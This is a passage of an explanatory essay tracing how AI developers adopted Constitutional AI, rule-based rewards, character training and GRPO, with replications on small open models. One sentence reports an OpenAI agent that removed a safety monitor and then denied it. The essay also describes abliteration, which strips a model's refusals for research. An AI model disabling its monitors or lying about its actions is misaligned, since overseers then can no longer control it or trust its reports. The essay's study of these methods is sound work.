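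Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on these models, names Constitutional AI as an inspiration and describes using variants of Google's own content policies as constitutions. A language model used this text to revise answers and to choose between candidates, which correspond to Anthropic's two kinds of AI judgement. Google copied the method, credited its source, and sensibly used its own policies in place of Anthropic's principles. A company that already has a content policy doesn't need to invent principles, and its lawyers and policy staff have presumably debated the wording for years.

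Google reported that its overall safety recipe had dealt with most of the harmful text cases it had identified, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. The constitutional component was only one part of that recipe, and Google did not publish results with and without it. Google researchers had shown how to run such a comparison a few months earlier, so the omission probably reflects a choice about what to publish rather than a lack of ability.

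### DeepSeek's votes

DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 that it had used the Constitutional AI approach for more general questions, with DeepSeek-V3's own votes on answers as the feedback. No program can check answers to these questions, whereas DeepSeek could check answers in mathematics and code automatically.

Voting combines several verdicts on the same question. If each verdict is right 70 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time. But one model's errors are not independent. If DeepSeek-V3 tends to favor long or flattering answers, all five votes will tend to share that bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, identifies a biased or overconfident AI judge as a main risk, because training then optimizes for the judge's preferences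 instead of people's.

Google's results suggest that a model can learn from a judge no stronger than itself. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with a judge of the same size, people preferred its responses to those of a supervised fine-tuned model 68 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model as judge and starting point, with the judge's ratings serving directly as rewards, and people preferred the trained model's responses 66 percent of the time. DeepSeek's approach was therefore plausible, and the company reported a significant improvement in subjective evaluations.

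It is much less clear that DeepSeek adopted the parts of Constitutional AI that made it a safety technique. Its short account mentions "constitutional" inputs but does not list any principles, describe critiques and revisions, or report any effect on refusals. Anthropic had used people to judge helpfulness and AI to judge harm, whereas DeepSeek presented AI judgement as a way to improve answers to open-ended questions in general. This counts as use in a released model because DeepSeek reported it, but the account gives little evidence of how well DeepSeek used the method. This use also fits the commercial explanation.

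### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI described a related idea in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. During RLHF, GPT-4 itself used a written rubric to sort answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The category then affected the reward. OpenAI called these classifiers rule-based reward models.

A fuller version appeared in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). OpenAI starts from two kinds of policy, one on which content is allowed and one on how the model should behave when it isn't. If a request calls for a firm refusal, for example, the best answer is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Judgemental language makes an answer worse, and disallowed content makes it the worst of all. A language model checks for each of these features separately. OpenAI then fits a weight to each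 feature so that the combined reward puts answers in the right order:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on indicate which features an answer has, and the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained without safety data. The numbers below are invented. The weights are +1 for an apology, −1 for judgemental language and −4 for disallowed content.

| Answer to a request for a firm refusal | Helpfulness score | Features | Total reward |
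|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dangerous instructions | 2.0 | Disallowed content (−4) | −2.0 |
| Apologises, then lectures the user | 0.5 | Apology (+1), judgemental (−1) | 0.5 |
| Apologises briefly and declines | 0.3 | Apology (+1) | 1.3 |

The helpfulness score alone would have ranked the dangerous answer first. With the rules added, the brief refusal scores higher, and if OpenAI later decides that apologies are annoying, it can change a weight without collecting new comparisons. The judge's task is also easier than in Anthropic's method, because it has to detect an apology or a lecture, whereas Anthropic's feedback model had to decide which of two answers was less harmful overall.

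OpenAI reported a score of 97.1 on a combined measure of safe answers and unnecessary refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. It released code and example data for fitting the weights. A small developer would still have to write or borrow the policies that determine what the model refuses.

The timing suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar methods independently. OpenAI had already finished pretraining GPT-4 when Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, so it was probably working on post-training by then. The labs already knew the underlying ideas. *Constitutional AI* says that earlier studies of self-critique, one of them from OpenAI, used methods very similar to its own supervised stage. It also notes a resemblance to Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose designers had divided harmlessness into separate rules. Two of its co-authors,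 Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had helped write the 2017 paper on RLHF that both companies built on. OpenAI's staff may have heard about Anthropic's work before publication and been influenced by it, but the shared background is enough to explain the similarity.

In its 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, OpenAI discusses Constitutional AI and objects that such general principles leave the model too much discretion. This shows that OpenAI understood the method and preferred its own, much as Meta had tried PPO before choosing DPO.

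### How much the lags tell us

| Developer | First released model with documented use | Months after *Constitutional AI* | Relation to Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 | Probably a parallel invention |
| Google | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | 12 | Acknowledged and modified |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 24 | Named, with few details |

If OpenAI invented its method independently, its three months should not count as an adoption lag. That leaves Google and DeepSeek as adopters. Google, which does far more alignment research, adopted the technique a year faster, which is consistent with the prediction that developers with more alignment staff adopt techniques sooner.

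The difference in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek was founded only in 2023 and could not have adopted anything in the first months after Anthropic's paper. Google was also much larger and had been training language models for years. The two companies also adopted different things. Google used principles to reduce harm and tied them to an existing policy, as we would expect of a developer with safety staff. DeepSeek used its model's judgement to improve general answers, which mostly required people who could run reinforcement learning well. This difference in purpose supports the prediction better than the difference in timing does, but the companies' priorities could explain it as easily as their expertise. A developer that cares little about refusals will hire few people to work on them and have little reason to adopt techniques for them.

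### From principles to reasons

Anthropic has since changed what it means by a constitution. Claude's first public constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for the model and names several Claude models among the contributors. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had moved away from instructions such as choosing the least racist or sexist answer and now tries to teach the model why it should act in certain ways. Some firm prohibitions remain, including one on helping with biological weapons.

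Anthropic argues that a model that has absorbed the reason for a rule may be able to extend it to cases the rule's writer didn't anticipate. The 2022 method did little to teach reasons directly. The model trained on finished answers in the first stage, without the critiques that had led to them, and on a single score in the second. Two models could learn to refuse the request to hack a neighbour's wifi in the same words, one because hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and the other because the request contained the word "hack". Only the second would also refuse someone who asked how to hack their own router to test its security.

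According to Enterprise AI World, Claude now uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data:

- material that helps it learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- answers that agree with the constitution's values
- rankings of possible answers

The last two resemble the revisions and comparisons of 2022, and Anthropic says the whole approach grew out of techniques it has used since 2023. The first is the clearest departure, since it teaches the model about the document as well as the behaviour the document calls for. Anthropic says it believes that explaining reasons is valuable. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same desired behaviour, including the reasons for only one, and comparing them in situations that neither saw in training.

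In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to consult written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained the latest revision, dated 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values. The most basic is to be faithful to what people intend, and the others are to limit harm, to be honest and open, to support people's own choices, and to act with care. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

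A Chinese news report on the revision, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), said it echoed Constitutional AI. The resemblance is shallow, because any developer that writes down its aims will produce something like a list of principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the philosophy largely unchanged. In his reading, OpenAI still writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and the two documents have, if anything, moved further apart. OpenAI also dropped passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz regretted. None of this is evidence that OpenAI adopted Anthropic's training method.

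### A published document and a trained model

Copying the principles takes no research. Anthropic released its 2026 constitution under a Creative Commons licence that waives copyright (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). OpenAI did the same with an earlier version of the Model Spec, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. A hobbyist could paste either document into a chatbot's instructions in a few minutes.

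Even the company that wrote such a document can struggle to train a model to follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. It has been exploring new training methods to teach the five values and promises to share results later (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

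Some of the new guidance is also hard to turn into a training signal. The Spec allows the model to point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the model must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A classifier can easily detect an apology, but it is much harder to write a check that separates a useful warning from a paternalistic one. A judge that confuses the two will train the model to make the same mistake.

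Microsoft's AI division released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Counting published codes as adoption would date Microsoft's adoption to eight months after Anthropic's new constitution, even though Microsoft had not yet trained a model on the draft.

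Anthropic now explains its principles more fully than it did in 2022 but discloses less about how it trains on them. In 2022 its principles were a few dozen short prompts, designed without much care, but it published the number of training examples, the learning rate, the treatment of uncertain labels and the symptoms of training for too long. In 2026 it published a carefully argued constitution and named the kinds of data it makes from it. An outside developer would most need to know the proportions of that data, the order of training and how Anthropic combines it with reinforcement learning for other skills, but these are details of character training, about which frontier labs disclose very little. The developer could still use the 2022 recipe to train on the new constitution. However, that recipe draws one short principle at a time and asks a multiple-choice question about it, so the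 developer would first have to break the constitution's long chain of reasoning into short rules.

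## Constitutional AI in small open-weight models

Since 2024, small teams and individuals have tried Constitutional AI on open-weight models of about 1 to 20 billion parameters, with mixed results. The largest model in Anthropic's original paper had 52 billion. When an attempt goes badly, the model may be too weak to criticise its own answers, the paper may have left out an important detail, or the team may have too few people to find out what went wrong. More research staff would directly help only with the last problem.

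### Hugging Face's recipe for Mistral 7B

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* came out in February 2024, about fourteen months after Anthropic's paper and two months after Gemini 1.0. It was a demonstration with public code and data, while Gemini was a product, so its delay after Anthropic's paper is not strictly comparable with Google's.

The team had Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model with few guardrails, answer about 42,600 harmful prompts that Anthropic had released. The same model then criticised and revised each answer according to Anthropic's principles. The team used half of the results for supervised fine-tuning and half for DPO. In every preference pair, the team labelled the revision as preferred and the original as rejected, whereas Anthropic had an AI model compare answers. This removes the need for an AI judge, but if a revision is worse than the original, it is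 still labelled as preferred.

The principles alone were not enough to get usable revisions from Mistral. Some began with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which a model trained on them would have learned to repeat. Hugging Face reduced the problem by showing Mistral worked examples of critiques and revisions. Anthropic had published its own examples, but the Hugging Face team wrote new ones because the underlying models were so different. The team warned that small models in particular need careful prompts, worked examples or some cleaning of their answers.

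The trained model avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a model trained without the constitutional data. When the team added a well-known jailbreak, the trained model avoided it on five prompts and the other model on one. The DPO stage did not change these results. Ten prompts from the same collection as the training data can show a large effect but little else. The model's MT-Bench score for general chat rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38, when the team mixed constitutional data into the fine-tuning. Hugging Face thought this was probably because Mistral's own chat model, which wrote the revisions, was already strong.

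### Zhang's replication on Llama 3 8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, a single-author paper from Stanford, Zhang (2025) tried Constitutional AI on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Zhang reported knowing of no detailed work on how well the method performs on smaller models, although Hugging Face had published its recipe the year before. Recognising useful outside knowledge is the first part of absorptive capacity, and a researcher working alone has fewer colleagues who might mention such work.

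The replication had four steps:

1. Zhang fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, so that it could hold a conversation. This model was also the baseline for the tests.
2. The model answered harmful questions from Anthropic's public dataset, then criticised and revised its answers according to randomly drawn principles. Zhang collected about 11,000 of these conversations and used 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning.
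3. The fine-tuned model answered harmful questions twice, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. This gave about 6,000 preference pairs, 5,000 of them for training. Zhang discarded the 3 percent of cases in which GPT-4o had no preference.
4. Zhang trained the model on these pairs with DPO, in place of Anthropic's reward model and reinforcement learning.

The share of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent, a relative drop of 40.8 percent. (The abstract mistakenly attributes this result to MT-Bench.) This is a success for training on a few thousand examples, though the model still complied with about two in five requests. Its average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, a drop of 9.8 percent.

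Zhang suggested that the model was less helpful because it now declined some toxic questions. That can't explain much of the loss, since MT-Bench mostly asks for ordinary things like writing, mathematics and code. The training choices offer a better explanation:

| | Bai and colleagues, 52B | Hugging Face, 7B | Zhang, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 182,831 | About 42,600 | About 11,000 |
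| Revisions of each answer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Worked examples for critiques | Yes | Yes, newly written | None described |
| Helpful answers mixed in with the revisions | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Judge for the preference pairs | Anthropic's own model | None (the revision always wins) | GPT-4o |
| Second stage | Reinforcement learning | DPO | DPO |
| MT-Bench after training | Not tested | Slightly higher | 9.8% lower |

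Hugging Face's model was slightly smaller than Zhang's and did not become less helpful, so small size alone does not cause the loss. The most relevant difference is probably that Hugging Face fine-tuned on a large set of ordinary conversations along with the revisions. Anthropic had also included helpful data to avoid this loss. Zhang's scores fell 19 percent on follow-up questions and 3 percent on first questions. Training on answers to single questions may have made the model worse at continuing a conversation.

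Zhang's account includes neither the helpful data nor the worked examples, although Anthropic's paper describes both. A reader with limited time may not see which steps are safe to skip.

### Was it model collapse?

Zhang's final model sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering further help. Zhang called this model collapse and concluded that self-improvement is an "emergent property" that appears only in larger models.

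Model collapse usually refers to the damage that builds up when models train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to wide attention. One form of it is the loss of rare content. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's answers mentions an unusual fact, and a new model learns only from 100 of the first model's answers. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case neither the new model nor its successors can learn it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors level off if the original human text stays in the training data, but keep growing if each generation's output replaces the previous data.

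Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some contradictory. All eight concern repeated rounds of training new models on data that models produced. Zhang's model went through only about two such rounds, training first on its own revisions and then on pairs of its own answers. This does not rule out collapse, because *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the damage can appear after a few rounds and that the text starts to look templated.

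But Zhang also found a more specific cause. Many revisions in the fine-tuning data ended in repeated emojis, and the model had apparently generalised from repeating emojis to repeating sentences. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists the amplification of such artifacts as related to model collapse but separate from it, and artifact amplification describes Zhang's case better than collapse does.

Zhang argued that a larger model would have handled the emojis, but never trained one. Zhang relied instead on a comparison with Anthropic's published results, which came from different data and a different training algorithm. Larger models have had similar trouble. Anthropic's over-trained models added stock reassurances, and Meta's Llama 3 models repeated themselves, which Meta suspected was due to how DPO handles formatting tokens. Zhang also ran DPO on a Llama 3 model, so the same fault may have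 contributed to the emoji problem. Separating these explanations would require training the 8-billion-parameter model on cleaned revisions and a larger Llama model on the original revisions with their emojis.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) offer some evidence in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that the choice of data matters for small models. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on their own output for ten generations. Without filtering, the models first got better at compositional language (building meanings out of reusable parts), then worse. Filtering the output by how well it served a task prevented the decline, but random filtering did not.

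Other researchers have begun to repeat Zhang's conclusion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the experiment to support the general claim that Constitutional AI's synthetic data can make smaller models collapse. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim because it covered only one model, which had emojis in its training data.

### Can a small model criticise itself?

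Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, studied self-criticism more directly. They tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was R1-Distill-Llama, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B on the output of its reasoning model R1.

All four models would normally refuse many harmful requests. Anthropic had started from its own helpful-only model, but outside developers can rarely get one. Chacón Menke and Tan instead used "abliteration", which suppresses refusals by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The researchers did not train the models on the revisions, so the study does not show whether training would have worked or caused collapse.

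| Model | Reduction in harm | Typical failure | General knowledge (MMLU), after abliteration | Moral judgement, before → after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Strongest, with no harm left in several categories | Either of the two below | 55.7% | 56.8% → 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strong | Noticed the harm but only added warnings | 68.1% | 60.2% → 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Limited | Did not notice the harm | 71.2% | 73.7% → 71.8% |
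| Qwen 2.5 7B | Limited | Did not notice the harm | 70.6% | 73.7% → 53.7% |

R1-Distill-Llama had by far the lowest knowledge score of the four models but did best, perhaps because it had learned to reason before answering. This is evidence against the explanation that small models failed because they knew too little. Gemma 2 was the largest of the four and did poorly. Some critiques from Gemma 2 and Qwen even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

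Abliteration had damaged Qwen, however. Its score on moral judgement fell almost to the 50 percent expected from guessing, because it nearly always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. It could still recognise harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Its poor critiques may therefore be due more to abliteration than to its size. Gemma's moral judgement suffered much less, so such damage is a weaker explanation for its failures.

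An earlier Anthropic study, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), found that models could avoid biased or harmful answers when told to, but only if they had at least 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) then found the same ability in Microsoft's Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion. On questions about social bias, Phi-3 did better than every Llama 2 model they tested, up to 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues thought Phi-3's safety training was part of the reason.

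Both studies tested whether a model follows an instruction to be fair, which is easier than finding the fault in an answer it has already written. When Liu and colleagues asked models to explain how to avoid bias before answering, only the 70-billion-parameter model benefited on every task, which is evidence for Zhang's view. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence against it, because writing a critique first made revisions less harmful in small models but not in large ones. They also found that models get better at identifying harm as they become more capable, so size probably matters to some degree. These results don't establish a size below which the method stops working.

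Apparent self-correction can also be misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined small and medium-sized models that revised their answers to questions with known solutions. Nearly all of the change in their scores came from whether the scoring program could read the answers, not from whether the answers had improved.

A model that judges badly can still learn from its own answers if other models judge them. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), working at Samsung, first removed the safety training from four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. An automated system then wrote attacks adapted to each model's weaknesses, the model wrote several answers to each attack, and two larger models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained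 each model with a variant of DPO for five to eight rounds, using about 1,000 pairs per round.

On harmful prompts, the models' safety scores improved by 41.2 percent on average, and their helpfulness scores fell by 9.4 percent. Some of that fall is desirable, because complying with a harmful request counts as helpful. Scores on general benchmarks did not drop. The models were also safer than copies trained on a human-labelled dataset of about 70,000 examples, by 17.1 percent according to an automated scorer and 7.9 percent according to people.

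These models were at most a quarter the size of Zhang's and went through more rounds of training on their own answers. Like Zhang, who used GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers, Saha and colleagues relied on outside judges, so neither experiment tested pure self-improvement. A small developer whose model is a poor critic can download a better one to critique its answers.

### Open attempts at character training

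Missing details are a bigger problem for character training, because Anthropic has never published its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that deliberately gives bad advice.

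For "Open Character Training", researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer the larger model's answers. Like Meta, they added a supervised term to the DPO loss. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on this text.

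To test how deeply the training had changed the model, the researchers began a conversation with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue it. A classifier then tried to recognise the intended character in the continuation. It scored between 0.66 and 0.84 out of 1 for models trained only with DPO, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after they were also trained on self-generated text. Training a small model on its own output thus made the new character more stable. The researchers saw some model collapse, which they treated as a lack of variety in the data. Adding the conversations, which were much more varied than the reflections, reduced it.

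The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 percent with both the loving character and another meant to help humanity flourish. The evidence on the characters is somewhat circular, because GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of which answers were more coherent. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would have strengthened the results.

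*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model being trained as the teacher, rather than a larger model. The teacher receives the constitution as input, and the model in training learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without receiving the constitution itself.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution. They began with invented documents about the constitution, then used answers the model had written with the constitution in its context, and finally applied reinforcement learning, using a Claude model to score how well it followed the rules. The constitution included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation, and also to prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two rules made it easy to see whether training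 had worked, since the original model had neither preference. After training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and its scores on science questions and instruction-following were close to the original's.

Later training could undo much of this. The researchers rewarded both the original and the character-trained models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers 82 percent of the time and the character-trained ones 60 percent, but by step 120 the rates were about the same. A developer that trains a model for other skills after character training would need to test its character again.

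Khursheed and colleagues also came close to testing Anthropic's belief that a model should learn the reasons for its rules. They compared constitutions that had the same rules but offered either no reasons, a statement that the constitution assigns the rules, or a justification based on American interests. The choice made little difference. But the justification was rather contrived, and earlier work they cite found that explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

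Both of the larger projects had a co-author at Anthropic, and Nathan Lambert also worked on *Open Character Training*. Outsiders can't tell how closely either method resembles the one used for Claude, or how much these researchers' experience made up for what Anthropic has not published. Since November 2025, people without such colleagues have been able to download the researchers' account of a working method.

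### Finding the fault with one or two people

Running the 2022 Constitutional AI recipe no longer takes many people. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, describe a course project on which they spent four to five hours a week for a month. They used Hugging Face's scripts and ready-made data to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Each of the two stages took little more than an hour on a small sample of the data. *contextual constitutional ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the recipe, using 3,000 harmful prompts for each stage and some general data to keep the model helpful.

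Evaluating the result takes longer. Moodley and Kapros left evaluation for a later post. Zhang did evaluate the model, traced the repeated endings to the emojis and proposed having another model clean the revisions, but considered this beyond the scope of the paper. With a dataset of 10,000 examples, deleting the emojis and retraining would probably have taken little effort and would have tested the diagnosis. Hugging Face's team had caught a similar defect, the unwanted opening phrases, while preparing its data.

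Zhang's experiment is therefore the clearest case here of a failure that more staff could have fixed, though not necessarily alignment researchers. Anyone who regularly prepares training data would know to look for repeated characters. Safety expertise would have been more useful for questions Zhang did not test, such as whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests and which kinds of attack made up the 42 percent that still succeeded.

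## Group relative policy optimization: a method from a developer with no published safety research

DeepSeek has no publications in the Future of Life Institute's count of safety research, yet developers around the world now train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it published in 2024. GRPO makes a model more likely to write whatever earns a high score, so it can be used for capability or alignment, depending on what earns the score. Most developers have used it mainly for mathematics, coding and agent tasks, so its spread is a fairly good test of what general training staff can adopt without much help from alignment researchers.

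### Scoring answers against each other

PPO needs a network that estimates the expected score, so that training can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, pointed out that this value network is usually about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train, because it has to make an estimate at every token (a word or word piece) while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. GRPO replaces the network with a comparison:

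1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A reward model or a program scores each one.
3. The developer subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. As in PPO, there is a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

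Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and gets only the first right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so the table includes invented answer lengths.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Length in tokens | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
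| A (right) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | 200 | +8.7 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 100 | −5.8 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 200 | −2.9 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 1,000 | −0.6 |

If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on school problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on competition problems. Three of the paper's four core contributors did the work as interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities.

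### Rewards that a program can check

In that first experiment, DeepSeek used a trained reward model to score the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Lambert and Timbers trace the name to the Allen Institute's Tülu 3.

A checking program has no learned judgement for the model to exploit, so developers can often drop the drift penalty and the frozen copy of the model that the penalty requires. The program can still be wrong, and preparing questions for it takes work. For *DAPO* (2025), a project led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, researchers rewrote 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number. If a solution had the form (a + √b)/c, they changed the question to ask for a + b + c, which a simple program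 can check reliably.

The same arithmetic works for safety training. If a model earned 1 for declining to help with a weapon and 0 for helping, GRPO would teach it to refuse. Alibaba used GRPO partly to make Qwen2.5 less harmful. GRPO does not determine which requests a model should refuse, and a score that rewarded every refusal would produce a useless assistant.

### Eleven slow months and two fast ones

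GRPO spread slowly at first. Alibaba described using it in December 2024, ten months after the DeepSeekMath paper. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose training centred on GRPO with verifiable rewards. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first.

By March, ByteDance and a group in Singapore had each tried to reproduce the approach and published corrections to GRPO. Meta researchers had used GRPO to train SWE-RL, which fixed 41 percent of the problems in a standard software benchmark, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success.

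Other developers adopted GRPO after R1 showed how much the method could achieve. The formula was already public, and nothing suggests that these developers hired new experts in early 2025. The delay in adoption therefore seems to have depended more on their reasons to try GRPO than on their ability to use it.

### The repairs by outside teams

R1's results were not easy to reproduce. The DAPO team first ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same model. The team suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details, and found four changes that together raised its score to 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One of the four, the handling of overlong answers, takes up two rows of the table below.

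| Change, each added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token in the batch equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The second change loosens the limit on updates that GRPO took from PPO. With the usual setting, a token's probability can grow by at most 20 percent before the model writes new answers. A token with a probability of 1 percent can therefore rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can become nearly certain. This holds back unusual ideas, and the model soon writes almost the same answer every time. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent kept the answers more varied. The final change deals with groups like the one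 in which all four answers are right, which use computing time even though the model learns nothing from them. Because the team added the changes one after another, the measured gain from each might have been different in another order.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in GRPO's formula. They worked at Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singapore internet company, and at two Singapore universities. The first bias makes training favour long wrong answers over short ones. In the table of four answers, D is as wrong as B, but each of its tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty because D is ten times as long. Liu and colleagues argued that this bias could explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had read as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained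 Language Models* (2026) later reported that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If only one of 64 answers is right, its advantage is 7.9, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the advantages are 0.98 and 0.5. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

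Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In their comparison, it made wrong answers much shorter at about the same accuracy, so the change mainly saves computing power. They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in 27 hours on eight A100 chips. The model scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 (13 right answers), up from 16.7 percent with the same prompt format before training. However, the starting model was already strong at mathematics, and AIME has only 30 questions a year.

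The same length bias was found in five free implementations of PPO, including the one in TRL, the library behind Zephyr. TRL's users inherited an error that had gone uncorrected since before GRPO existed. Finding it required comparing the code with the mathematics.

Both teams published their code, and others quickly adopted the fixes. By June 2025, *Gazal-R1* (2025) had used DAPO's equal weighting of tokens to train a medical reasoning model, three months after DAPO was published. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November 2026, still teaches both sets of changes.

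### Merging specialists in 2026

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which merges specialist models into one, spread even faster. Developers who train one model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks together often find that improving one skill weakens another. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, presented the method as a solution in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) in January. Its specialists, most of them trained with reinforcement learning, correct the general model, or student, through a reward for every token:

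log(specialist's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

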